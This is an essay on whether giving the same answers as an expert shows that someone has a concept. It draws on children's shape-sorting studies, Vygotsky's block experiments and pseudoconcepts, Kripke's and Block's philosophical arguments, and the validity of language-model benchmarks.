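# Whether matching expert answers shows possession of a concept, in children and in language models

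## Why the same answers can come from different rules

Psychologists who want to know whether a child has a concept usually compare the child's answers with an adult's. People who evaluate language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own) similarly compare a model's answers with an expert's. But different rules can lead to the same answers. Suppose two children each take all the triangles out of a box of shapes and put them in a pile. One child groups them because they look alike, each with a flat base, a point at the top and sides of about the same length, while the other groups them because each has three sides. If all the triangles in the box are the kind found in picture books, the two piles will be identical. A long, thin, lopsided triangle would show which child used which rule, because only the child who goes by the number of sides would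 add it to the pile.

The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of *triangle* is all triangles, including thin ones. A *surface cue* is a directly observable feature that usually accompanies a concept but does not define it, such as a point at the top. The thin triangle is a *dissociating item*, meaning that using the concept leads to a different answer than using the surface cue. What it takes to have a *concept* is disputed, but for now we need only distinguish having a concept from giving the answers that someone who has it would give.

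Some different rules pick out exactly the same things. A closed figure with straight sides has three sides exactly when it has three corners, so no card could distinguish a child who counts sides from one who counts corners. A child who looks for a typical picture-book triangle is using a narrower rule, and will give the same answers as the other two only if the box contains no unusual triangles.

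In *Taking Shape*, Fisher, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2013) analysed how 60 four- and five-year-olds sorted shapes after spending about 15 minutes with them. A third of the children had played freely with shape cards and sticks, a third had watched an experimenter work out what makes a shape "real", and a third had worked it out with the experimenter. Each child then sorted new cards into real and fake shapes. Each kind of shape had three typical examples, three valid but unusual ones, and four invalid ones, which had a gap in the outline or the wrong number of sides. Children in the free-play group accepted 55% of the typical triangles as real, 10% of the unusual ones and 10% of the invalid ones, so they treated unusual triangles much like figures that weren't triangles. Children who had worked out the rule with the experimenter accepted 85%, 68% and 18%, respectively.

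A child who judged only by looks would get seven of the ten triangle cards right, and would have got a perfect score if the researchers had left out the three unusual triangles. But the free-play group also rejected nearly half of the typical triangles, so they were hardly following a single visual rule. The researchers did not test any of the children before the training.

Counting sides may not show that a child has the true concept. Several children who had only watched the experimenter went on to count sides and corners at random, reached six on a triangle, and called it a fake. Fisher and colleagues concluded that these children had learned that counting was important without learning why. Satlow and Newcombe (1998), in *When is a triangle not a triangle?*, found that older children relied more on definitions and less on looks than younger ones, and that the change came at different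 times for different shapes, so a child may judge one shape by its definition and another by its appearance.

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term *pseudoconcept* for a child's grouping that matches an adult's but that the child arrived at differently. He wrote that the child "thinks the same thing in a different way" (quoted in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on Language and Thought*).

### A worked example with 100 items

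An invented test with round numbers shows how much a good score can hide. The test has 100 items. The concept applies to 50 of them (the positives) and does not apply to the other 50 (the negatives). A surface cue gives the right answer on 90 items and the wrong answer on ten, namely five positives and five negatives. A sorter who follows only the cue produces these answers:

| | Sorter answers "yes" | Sorter answers "no" |
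|---|---|---|
| Concept applies | 45 | 5 |
| Concept does not apply | 5 | 45 |

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the sorter matches the answer key. Here it is (45 + 45) / 100 = 0.90.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. Chance agreement is what we would expect if the sorter and the expert who wrote the key each kept their own proportion of "yes" and "no" answers but assigned them at random. Each says "yes" half the time, so they would both say "yes" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the items and both say "no" on another 0.25, for a chance agreement of 0.50. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

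*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the sorter's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the positives that the sorter found. Both are 45 of 50 here, so F1 is 0.90.

Researchers use kappa and F1 alongside accuracy because, when a concept is rare, a sorter can get high accuracy by always answering "no". If only five items in 100 were positive, this sorter would have an accuracy of 0.95, with a kappa of 0 and, by the usual convention, an F1 of 0. However, a sorter who follows a good cue can score well on kappa and F1 too. The cue-follower in the table has respectable scores on all three measures but gets none of the ten dissociating items right.

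A careless sorter who has the concept but slips at random on five positives and five negatives produces the same table and the same three scores as in the previous case. Her slips can fall on any item, so on average she gets nine of the ten dissociating items right, a difference the totals don't show.

The scores also depend heavily on which items are chosen for the test. With 50 dissociating items, split evenly between positives and negatives, the cue-follower would have an accuracy of 0.50, a kappa of 0 and an F1 of 0.50. With no dissociating items, the same cue-follower would score 1.00 on all three.

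### Reliability and construct validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, for instance with a second coder or on another day. Kappa is a common way to report it. Following a cue does not reduce reliability. Two sorters who follow the same cue agree on all 100 items, for a kappa of 1.00, even though both get the same ten wrong. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure rather than something correlated with it. A high kappa between a language model and trained coders shows that their labels mostly match, but not whether the model used the coders' concept to reach them.

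For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is meant to measure. In 12.3%, the test-makers took all their items from whatever sources were easily available, and in another 27.0% they took some that way. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on those questions is poor evidence of success with larger numbers. Items written for another purpose can easily share a feature that makes them easier to answer and that the new test-maker never noticed.

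The review also relied on experts applying concepts, and their agreement was moderate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, averaged 0.524 across 30 questions. The review's percentages are therefore best read as approximate.

A triangle has a definition, so a tester knows which cards are dissociating items. But of the articles that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% dealt with something whose definition is contested, such as "harmlessness". A tester who cannot say what the concept includes and excludes will have trouble writing items on which the concept and the cue give different answers.

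### Two arguments that answers never settle the rule

More dissociating items would repair the invented test. Two philosophical arguments from the early 1980s suggest that the repair can never be complete.

Saul Kripke set out one of them in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In the short version that Verheggen gives in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a person has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

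- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, she ought to answer 5 to go on as before. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild but not logically impossible, so if it is false, some fact about her should rule it out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the facts that Kripke rejects as grounds for saying a person means plus rather than another function, quus. Her past answers fit both functions. She may have learned a general instruction for adding, but the words of the instruction are open to the same sort of odd reading. She may be disposed to give the sum if anyone asks, but she has no such disposition for numbers too large for her to handle, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers.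 Kripke also thinks it doesn't help that addition is the simpler hypothesis.

Kripke's sceptic draws a larger conclusion, that there is no fact about what anyone means by anything. Kripke found this intolerable and looked for a way to keep ordinary talk of meaning without such facts. Other philosophers reply that a better account of dispositions would meet the challenge, or that meaning something is a basic fact that needs no reduction. A tester can accept that any finite set of answers fits more than one rule without settling that debate. A test has to rule out only the other rules that the sorter being tested could plausibly have picked up, which are far fewer than all possible rules. It has to rule out sorting by looks, for example, because there is plenty of reason to think that four-year-olds do this, but it can ignore rules like quus, which nobody has any reason to think people use.

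The other argument comes from the philosopher Ned Block, whose *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagines a machine that converses by typing. There are only finitely many conversations that anyone could type in an hour, and Block supposes that a large team of programmers has written down all the sensible ones, perhaps by deciding each time what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine does the same with the stored conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It will reply sensibly to anything, yet in Block's words it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers supplied the intelligence in its replies.

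Block's machine is a harder case than quus, because a single sum with large numbers would expose someone who added by quus. The machine's programmers have already provided for every question that could be asked within its hour, so there are no dissociating items, and the difference can be found only by examining how the machine works inside.

Critics can say that Block is merely giving "intelligent" a new meaning, since people ordinarily judge intelligence by what someone can do. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. When people learn this, they stop treating the games as evidence of Jones's talent, without changing the meaning of any word. A later journal article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour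 shows this, and that Block was wrong to appeal to its inner processes.

Block's machine would need an unimaginably long list, and he anticipates the complaint that it is possible only in a strange sense of "in principle". His argument gives a good reason to deny that right answers *guarantee* understanding, but much less reason to dismiss them as evidence. No actual child or computer has room for such a list, and testing with a wide range of new questions will usually reveal the gaps in a shorter one.

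### What it takes to have a concept

Dummett, a British philosopher whom Block quotes as an opponent, judged understanding by behavior alone. He held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, people could credit it with understanding as rightly as they credit each other. This fits the view that a concept is an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example that having the concept *cat* might be being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The best argument for the ability view is that the alternative leads to a regress. If having the concept consisted in having an inner symbol for cats, something would have to make that symbol stand for cats and not for dogs. A second inner symbol would raise the same problem, so the explanation eventually has to stop at what the person can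 do.

On the ability view, people show that they possess a concept by using it widely, including with unusual examples, with new material and in inferences that follow from it. Researchers who study animals often use a similar standard. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, they ask whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category, and sometimes whether it has a representation that goes beyond what it can perceive. The weakness of this standard is that nobody has said how wide the use must be. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, objects more fundamentally to the ability view. He argues that people can get better at thinking but not at possessing a concept, so possession is more like a state than a skill.

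Others hold that the answers have to come from the right kind of inner process. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations because this helps explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, which is hard to explain unless they build thoughts out of reusable parts. Block's machine and his chess player also support the inner-process view. So does his everyday example of a series of movements that counts as throwing if it has one mental cause and as a dance to get ants off if it has another. On this view, evidence is anything that bears on how the answers came about, such as the pattern of a sorter's mistakes or a language model's computations.

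It is a mistake to insist on the human process. Block wrote that it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because their minds worked differently. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, make the same point with addition. A model that looks up sums in a table of memorised answers is not competent at addition, because it fails on sums outside the table, but a model with a general method is competent even if no human adds that way. By this standard, the inner-process view and the ability view will often lead to the same experiment, testing the system on new cases, because a general process keeps working on them. The two views differ on systems like Block's, which answer faultlessly using a process that is not general at all.

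Tyler Burge's view is the most generous of the three. In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), he describes a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. The patient also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong. Burge then imagines the same man, who has the same body and history and says the same things, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments. There, the man's belief about his thigh is not about arthritis. Nothing inside him differs between the two situations, so what he is thinking must depend partly on the people around him.

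This view is attractive because it fits ordinary conversation. The doctor's remark corrects the patient only if both of them are talking about arthritis, so the patient must already have had the concept, though he understood it only partially and relied on experts for the rest. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, reports that Burge has convinced most philosophers that someone can think with a concept without fully mastering it. On this view, the relevant evidence is how a person responds when an expert disagrees. A four-year-old who rejects a thin triangle, but takes an adult's word that it is one, would have been wrong about triangles all along. Defenders of the other two views would be more inclined to say that she had been thinking about something else. However, accepting a correction is an unreliable sign of deference to experts, because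 a child who accepted a false correction just as readily would only be giving in.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence too

Fisher and colleagues sensibly discarded the results of three children who could not count. A child who cannot count to three will do badly on a task about the number of sides, and her failure may have little to do with how well she understands triangles.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence from performance in such cases. Millière and Rathkopf define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and *competence* as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who knows the material can still perform badly because of panic. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière applies this distinction to grammar tests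 for language models. A model may fail because of how the researcher posed the question, or succeed by using a shallow shortcut that nobody controlled for.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank compared two ways to test a model's knowledge of grammar. A researcher can ask the model which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or check which one the model assigns the higher probability. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, which suggests that answering a question about grammar takes more than knowing the grammar. The paper relates this to research on young children, who often fail a task because of demands unrelated to the ability being tested.

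Katzir doesn't think the distinction applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes his view that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". The grammar result counts against this view. The same model does better or worse on the same pair of sentences depending on how the researcher measures its performance, and failure on one measurement can hardly show that the knowledge is missing when the other measurement detects it.

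The problem is worst for dissociating items, because the change that separates the concept from the cue often makes the item harder in some other way. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute of this kind over letter puzzles, in which the solver works out how one string of letters has changed and changes another string in the same way. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled puzzles require the solver to count positions in the new alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without help. The lower scores are consistent with both explanations, and both could be partly right. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the extra skill separately.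 If a model can count positions in a shuffled alphabet and still fails the puzzles, an inability to count doesn't explain the failure.

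## Vygotsky's blocks and the pseudoconcept

Psychologists in the early twentieth century often tested whether a child had a concept by asking her to define it. Vygotsky (1934), in chapter 5 of *Thinking and Speech*, gave two reasons for distrusting this method. First, a definition is a finished product, so a child who gives a good one may be repeating what an adult said. The experimenter learns how much the child knows and how well she speaks, but very little about how she thinks. Second, the method relies on words alone, whereas children form concepts while they look at things and handle them. Asking a child to explain one word with other words mainly shows which words she has learned to put together, not which things she would apply the word to.

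His colleague Leonid Sakharov (1930), in *Methods for investigating concepts*, pointed out that two children can give the same definition when one has memorised it and the other has worked it out. German psychologists called the first case *Scheinbegriffe* (quasi concepts) and the second *echte Begriffe* (genuine concepts), but had no reliable way to tell them apart. One of them, Lindworsky, wanted experimenters to ask each child what he meant by the words in his definition. Sakharov noted that those who ran mass tests had mostly not done this.

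Other psychologists had gone to the opposite extreme and used objects with hardly any words. Katz showed preschool children a red triangle and asked them to find exactly the same figure on a table that held only red circles and white triangles. Almost all the children took the red circles, so they could evidently pick out one feature, colour, and stick to it. But they also took the red circles when Katz asked for figures completely different from the red triangle, so his words had little influence on what they chose. Sakharov thought that such experiments missed the most important part of learning a concept, because in ordinary life a word directs the child's attention to particular features.

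### From Ach's figures to Sakharov's game

In 1921 the German psychologist Narziss Ach published a way to study words and things together. He made 48 cardboard figures in four colours, three shapes, two sizes and two weights, one for each combination. He invented four words to go with them. "Gatsun" meant big and heavy, "ras" big and light, "taro" small and heavy, and "fal" small and light. No everyday word has any of these meanings, so a five-year-old and an adult both had to learn them from scratch.

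For practice, Ach first put labels on the figures and had the child lift each one and read its label aloud. After several rounds he removed the labels and asked the child to find all the figures that had been labeled "gatsun". If she made a mistake, he told her so without saying where. He started with six figures and worked up to all 48, which took most children five to seven sessions. At the end he asked questions such as how a "gatsun" differs from a "ras".

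Ach wanted to show that linking words to things is not enough to produce a concept. Even after dozens of rounds of practice, people did not form one until they had a task that required it. Vygotsky accepted this but thought that having the right goal could not explain how anyone reaches it. The psychologist Uznadze had found that preschool children understand such a task much as adults do but solve it in a different way.

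Sakharov tried Ach's procedure in 1927 with 15 children and teenagers aged six to 17, five of whom had intellectual disabilities, and found several faults in it. Every child did the same monotonous lifting and reading during practice, so the experimenter could not see how the child understood the words. Ach's account of the stages in between came mostly from adults describing their own thoughts, which young children cannot do. The set of figures was also too orderly. Each large figure was either a "gatsun" or a "ras", so a child who had already removed every "ras" could find every "gatsun" by taking the remaining large figures, without weighing any of them. Sakharov thought that such shortcuts obscured what the words contributed.

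He therefore reversed the order. Ach's subjects learned all the words before they heard the task, whereas Sakharov's heard the task at the start, with all the objects in front of them, and then learned the names one at a time. This let the experimenter watch what each new name changed. Sakharov presented the procedure at a congress in Moscow on 1 January 1928 and died that May, and Vygotsky's group completed the studies without him. Vygotsky called the procedure the *functional method of dual stimulation* because the sorter works with two sets of stimuli, the objects and the words that may help to organise them.

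### How the task works

Sakharov used 20 to 30 wooden figures in five colours and five shapes. Some were short and others tall, and some were narrow and others wide. The set that later researchers use has 22 blocks. It comes from Hanfmann and Kasanin, who adapted the method in the United States, and Towsey and Macdonald (2009), in *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing and Other Vygotskian Constructs*, describe it. It has five colours and six shapes, again with two heights and two widths. In both sets each block has one of four nonsense names on its underside, and the name depends only on height and width together:

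| | Short | Tall |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | "bat" (Sakharov), "cev" (22-block set) | "dek" (Sakharov), "mur" (22-block set) |
| Wide | "rots" (Sakharov), "bik" (22-block set) | "mup" (Sakharov), "lag" (22-block set) |

The experimenter tells the child that the blocks are toys from a foreign country and turns one over to show its name. Suppose it is a short, narrow, red box called "bat". The child has to pick out all the other "bats" without looking underneath, and wins a sweet or a pencil for finding them all. If she takes every box-shaped block, the experimenter turns over one she left behind, a short, narrow, red, round block that is also called "bat". He leaves it face up beside the first, puts her blocks back, and asks her to try again. They repeat this until she has found all the "bats" and can say what the word means. In the 22-block version, players sort all the blocks into four groups,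 one for each name.

A wrong answer can be reasonable at this point. The two blocks the child has seen are both short, narrow and red. They rule out shape, but the name could still depend on colour, height, width or some combination of these. According to Sakharov, some children next took everything red, while others took all the boxes and cylinders, made up a set of different shapes, or repeated the choice they had just made. A child who takes everything red has used all the evidence so far, and she can learn that colour doesn't matter only by seeing another block.

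The solution is hard to see because colour and shape are far more noticeable than height and width. A systematic player of the 22-block version could rule both out early, since there are four names and neither five colours nor six shapes divide evenly into four groups. Two heights and two widths give exactly four combinations.

### Heaps and complexes

Vygotsky divided the groups that people made into several kinds, ordered roughly from the most primitive to the most advanced. In the earliest kind, the *heap*, the child puts blocks together because of how they strike her at that moment. She may guess at random, take blocks that lie next to each other, or combine blocks from heaps she has already made. Towsey and Macdonald observed a five-year-old who had some blocks in a curved row in front of her and others in the middle of the board. When they reminded her that she needed four groups, she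 explained that the row was "a earth" and the blocks in the middle were "a desert".

Vygotsky called the next stage thinking in *complexes*. A complex groups blocks by real likenesses, but the likeness can change from one block to the next. He compared a complex to a family name. No single shared feature identifies the Smiths, because people belong to the family by being related to other Smiths in various ways. He distinguished five types of complex.

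In an *associative complex*, each block resembles the sample in some way. If the sample is a yellow triangle, the child may add a yellow circle for its colour and then a blue triangle for its shape. The two added blocks share neither colour nor shape.

In a *collection*, the child adds blocks to complete a set in which no two are alike, for instance a red square and a blue circle to go with the yellow triangle. Vygotsky thought that children learn to group this way from everyday life, where a cup goes with a saucer and a spoon. An eight-year-old in Towsey and Macdonald's study explained one choice this way: "I put this one here because it is completely different!"

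The sample matters less in a *chain*, because each new block only has to resemble one already in the group. A child starts from the yellow triangle and picks several blocks with corners. One of these is blue, so she adds other blue blocks, some of them round, and then more round ones. The last block may have nothing in common with the first. Vygotsky found chains in early speech too. One child said "kva" for a duck on a pond, then for any liquid, including his milk. Later he used it for a coin with an eagle on it, and then for other round things.

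In a *diffuse complex* the child keeps to one kind of feature, such as shape, but lets it change a little with each block. The child follows the yellow triangle with a trapezoid, whose sharp corners look a little like a triangle's, then adds a square, a hexagon and finally a circle. Colour can change in the same way, from yellow to green to blue to black. A group like this has no natural boundary, because there is always another block that looks a bit like the last one.

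### The pseudoconcept

The fifth type of complex is the *pseudoconcept*. Given the yellow triangle, the child picks out all the triangles. Someone who counted sides would make the same group, but Vygotsky held that the child uses a simpler method, adding each triangle because it looks like the sample. This is how she would build an associative complex, except that here every block resembles the sample in the same way. The resulting complex has exactly the same extension as the concept.

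This group is still a wrong answer in the game, because the names depend on height and width. The child's group matches the ordinary concept *triangle*, which an adult might also try as a first guess. The triangles in the 22-block set are all isosceles, so that set, at least, has no thin, lopsided triangle to serve as a dissociating item.

Vygotsky does not explain in the chapter how he could tell that a child who had collected all the triangles was using a complex rather than a concept. He says only that his research indicates it, and he gives no record of a session from which a reader could judge. He admits that the boundary between a pseudoconcept and a true concept is extremely hard to find from outward form alone. He compares the pseudoconcept to a whale, which looks like a fish but whose origins place it with the mammals. Zoologists can support their classification with the whale's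 lungs and ancestry. A psychologist needs comparable evidence about the child, and the usual candidate is her reaction when a block in her group turns out to have the wrong name.

A child can also make the same pile with neither a concept nor a pseudoconcept. Vygotsky used *potential concept* for a grouping based on one feature that the child has separated from the rest and holds on to only out of habit. He thought that animals could do this, and cited experiments in which chickens learned to respond to a particular shape or colour. A child with a potential concept of triangles would sort more consistently than one with a complex, who may switch to colour at any moment. Vygotsky reserved "concept" for the more demanding case in which a person separates out several features, recombines them, and thinks with the combination. A word makes this possible by directing attention to the features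 that matter. The solution to the blocks has this form, since the sorter must separate height and width from everything else and combine them under one name.

### Why the difference goes unnoticed

Children rarely make chains with ordinary words for long because, according to Vygotsky, adults have already decided what the words cover. A child learning "dog" hears adults use the word for some animals and not for others, and her grouping follows theirs. But she cannot take over the adults' way of thinking along with the word, so she connects the members of the group in her own way. Vygotsky concluded that pseudoconcepts are the most common form of complex in preschoolers' everyday thinking, and sometimes the only one.

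As a result, a parent and a child can talk about the dog in the garden and mean the same animal, and nothing in an ordinary exchange would show that they group dogs differently. Vygotsky compared the child's words and the adult's to two descriptions of Napoleon, "the victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo", which pick out the same man but differ in meaning. He blamed this successful communication for misleading other psychologists, some of whom had claimed that three-year-olds already have all the intellectual operations of adolescents.

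The nonsense names are meant to remove the adults' influence. Nobody has ever shown the child what "bat" covers, so she has to form the group herself, which reveals her own way of grouping. Vygotsky considers the objection that this shows only what children would do if adults left them alone, which never happens. He replies that adult speech directs the child's thinking without changing its basic laws, so the experiment reveals laws that are there all along. But that is the point in dispute, because a child learns "dog" over months, from many dogs and many corrections, whereas in the game she has one or two examples and a strong temptation to go by colour. She might well group blocks by a likeness that changes from one block to the next and still have a single rule for dogs.

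Vygotsky looked for support among deaf children who had no spoken language, because his account predicts that their groupings should follow adults' less closely. He reports that they used one sign for "tooth", "white" and "stone" and added a gesture to show which they meant. This is thin evidence, since English speakers use "glass" for both a material and something to drink from without confusing the two. He also cites second-hand reports about schizophrenia and about what he called primitive peoples. In one of these, members of the Bororo, a Brazilian tribe, reportedly insisted that they were red parrots. Vygotsky suggests that their word for the parrot was a kind of family name covering both the birds and the tribe, but he had no block-sorting results from the Bororo to test this.

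Someone who shares Burge's view of concepts could accept all of Vygotsky's account of adult speech and still hold that a child already has the concept of a dog if her use of "dog" follows her parents' use. Vygotsky comes close to this view when he writes that a child has the concept "in itself" and "for others" before she has it "for itself". But he denies that using the word shows that she thinks as her parents do.

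### Adolescents and adults

Vygotsky claimed that thinking in true concepts becomes possible only in adolescence. He based this on his group's experiments and on the work of Rimat, who had adapted Ach's method and concluded that the ability to form new concepts independently increases sharply at about age 12.

Sakharov's account of the earlier studies makes this age look less secure. Ach tested only four children, aged five, six, seven and eight. The two youngest could not justify their choices properly and kept naming a single feature, such as weight, when the word depended on two. But the seven-year-old and the eight-year-old learned to choose the right figures and began to give both features as their reason, four years or more before Rimat's threshold. Rimat found that children of ten and eleven did too well on Ach's original procedure for it to distinguish the bright ones from the average,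 so he made it harder. His threshold came from a version for whole classes of 11- to 14-year-olds, who passed the figures round and then wrote answers to questions such as how to recognise a "gatsun", without sorting anything. Such a question is close to asking for a definition, the method that Vygotsky had rejected.

Vygotsky found that adolescents often solved the block problem correctly but, when he asked them to define the concept they had just used, listed the blocks it covered. In his words, the adolescent "uses the word as a concept, but defines it as a complex." They also had trouble applying the concept in new settings, especially abstract ones. So asking for a definition can mislead, since a child may recite one without having the concept and an adolescent may have the concept without being able to define it. Researchers have since reported language models that define a concept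 correctly and then misapply it.

Vygotsky thought that adults still use complexes. He compared the mind to the earth's crust, in which layers from different epochs lie side by side. An adult who mentions dishes or clothes often has a set of particular things in mind, as in a collection, and he thought that people's everyday concepts seldom rise above the level of the pseudoconcept. He wrote that such concepts may pass every test of formal logic and still be only general images of things by the stricter standard of dialectical logic, the logic of the Marxist tradition in which he worked.

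This concession complicates the comparison between children and adults. If the parent in the garden is also thinking in pseudoconcepts, then parent and child may be thinking about the dog in much the same way, except that the parent is also capable of thinking in true concepts. The concession also sets a very high standard for a true concept, and Vygotsky never states that standard precisely. Blunden (2009) collects passages from Vygotsky's work and argues that he regarded true concepts as a distinct mode of thought with its own conditions, not simply as the last step after complexes. Blunden adds that Vygotsky doesn't clearly explain in any of these passages what makes true concepts distinct.

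Blunden also objects to the blocks themselves. Paula (2009), in *Types of Generalization*, a message to an academic mailing list, quotes his complaint that the experimenters deliberately made the task unrelated to anything in the sorter's life, which makes it hard for the sorter to use conceptual thought at all. Defenders of the method can answer that familiar material would bring back the adult words whose influence Sakharov wanted to remove. Both points seem right. A child may fail to use an ability she has when the material is unfamiliar, and she may succeed with familiar material by following adults. A poor result with the blocks is therefore better evidence about how a child forms a new concept in unfamiliar conditions than about the concepts she already has.

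The chapter contains very little data that could settle these questions. Vygotsky says that more than 300 children, adolescents and adults took part, along with some people with intellectual or speech disorders, and he gives no other sample size. He does not say how many people of each age took part, how many made each kind of group, or how often two observers agreed on whether a group was a chain or a diffuse complex. Sakharov reports that some children first used a word as the name of one object, then for a family of objects, and then for a general idea, while others stopped at the family. He gives no numbers either. Even Towsey and Macdonald, who set out to repeat the study and largely support Vygotsky, mention difficulties with how he presented his evidence.

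Vygotsky also warned that his stages are idealised. Real children mix them, the stages do not appear in exactly the order he describes, and abstraction begins well before the pseudoconcept. This caution is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. A seven-year-old who solves the blocks could be an early case of conceptual thinking, and an adult who makes a chain could be reverting to complexes, so neither would count against the theory. Figures for each age would at least show how common such exceptions are, but later researchers had to collect them.

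## Testing for the pseudoconcept: correction, explanation and transfer

Imagine two children, Ana and Ben, playing the block game. They have seen that one of the triangles is a "mur", and each has put all five triangles in one corner of the board. Ana thinks that "mur" means triangle. Ben added each triangle because it looked like the sample. The experimenter now turns over another triangle, and the name underneath is "lag". Ana says that "mur" can't mean triangle, clears the corner and looks for another idea. Ben takes out the "lag" triangle and leaves the others. When the experimenter asks whether the remaining blocks still belong together as "murs", he says yes, because they are all triangles.

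This is the *correction test*, which can distinguish two children who made identical groups for different reasons. Ana grouped the triangles by one rule, that every triangle is a "mur". A triangle with another name shows that the rule is false, so she has no reason left to keep the rest. Ben compared the sample with each of the four other triangles. The new name undoes only one of those comparisons, so he still has a reason to keep the other three triangles. This follows from Vygotsky's distinction between concepts and complexes in *An Experimental Study of Concept Development*, his chapter on the blocks.

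Psychologists now quote a description of the test that Hanfmann and Kasanin, the American researchers who adapted the blocks, published in 1942, eight years after Vygotsky's death. Towsey and Macdonald, who call the moment of correction the "classic litmus test" for pseudoconcepts, cite a note in the 1986 English edition of Vygotsky's book. Blunden (2009), in *When is a concept really a concept?*, points out that the translator, not Vygotsky, added this note and took it from Hanfmann and Kasanin. In their account, people who treat the game as a problem of classification respond at once when shown that a block is wrong, with a remark such as "Aha! Then it is not colour", and remove everything they had put with the sample.

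A child can fail the correction test for reasons that have little to do with how she formed her group. Some children take the names for mere lettering, so they don't see a wrong name as evidence against their grouping. Others may expect a rule to have exceptions. An adult who learns that a whale is not a fish still reasonably believes that trout and cod are fish. Ana's response is right only for someone who assumes that the names follow a strict rule. A child can also pass the test without having had a rule to give up. If she thinks that one wrong block makes her whole answer wrong, she will clear the corner just as Ana did. Ana's remark about the shape is therefore better evidence that she was following a rule than the empty corner is.

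Real children also respond in ways that fit neither pattern. One 11-year-old girl in Towsey and Macdonald's study turned over a triangle in her "mur" group, found that it was a "lag", and said "Woo!" When the experimenter asked about this, she moved all the unturned triangles into the "lag" group, although the sample "mur", face up in front of her, was also a triangle. Like Ana, she treated the triangles as a unit, but she didn't notice that the sample contradicted her new idea.

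An 11-year-old boy in the same study had sorted the blocks by their number of faces. When a hexagonal block turned out to be a "mur", he said "Oh, no!" and explained that he had expected "murs" to have five faces and this one had six. The experimenter pointed out that it had eight. He replied that perhaps the rule was an even number, and turned over another block without changing his groups. An observer who watched only how he moved the blocks would have recorded a failure, but his remarks make it clear that he had a rule, saw that the block contradicted it, and tried to repair it.

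Blunden accepts that the test detects something but denies that this is conceptual thought. To pass, a child has to single out a feature, remember it and apply it consistently. In his reading of Vygotsky, this sort of logical thinking develops during the primary school years, before true concepts. He adds that conceptual thought often has to tolerate contradictions. Even solving the blocks doesn't meet his standard for a true concept, because no community uses the invented word and it plays no part in a wider system of ideas. The Soviet psychologist Davydov, whom Blunden quotes, made the related argument that if the pseudoconcept and the concept contain the same generalisation and differ only in how people reach it, the blocks cannot show what is special about concepts.

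These objections matter for Vygotsky's theory of adolescence, but they matter less for the narrower question of whether a child is following a rule or a series of likenesses. The correction test is relevant to that question whatever else a true concept requires.

### Sixty people in Johannesburg

In 2007, Towsey and Macdonald tested six groups of ten people: 3-, 5-, 8-, 11- and 15-year-olds, and adults aged 24 to 76. Each person started from the triangular "mur" and talked aloud while sorting, and the researchers filmed every session.

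They based their scoring on Hanfmann and Kasanin's method, which adds up nine ratings. Towsey's scoring notes, *In Search of Vygotsky's Blocks* (2006), explain how she applied it. Four ratings, each from one to three points, cover how the person understood the task, such as whether she looked for a principle and remembered that there had to be four groups. One of these four is for the correction test, where a person scores three if a turned block makes her change her whole hypothesis, two if she removes only that block, and one if she ignores the sample. Four more ratings, also from one to three, cover the solution: whether she reached it with insight, named size as the principle, combined height with width, and could sort the blocks again after the experimenter mixed them up. The ninth rating, worth up to 12 points, is for the most advanced level of thinking she showed during the session.

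Scores can range from 5 to 36. The minimum is 5 because each of the eight smaller ratings is worth at least one point and Towsey's lowest level of thinking is worth minus three. Players then did a separate transfer exercise, in which they applied the four names to glasses and candles.

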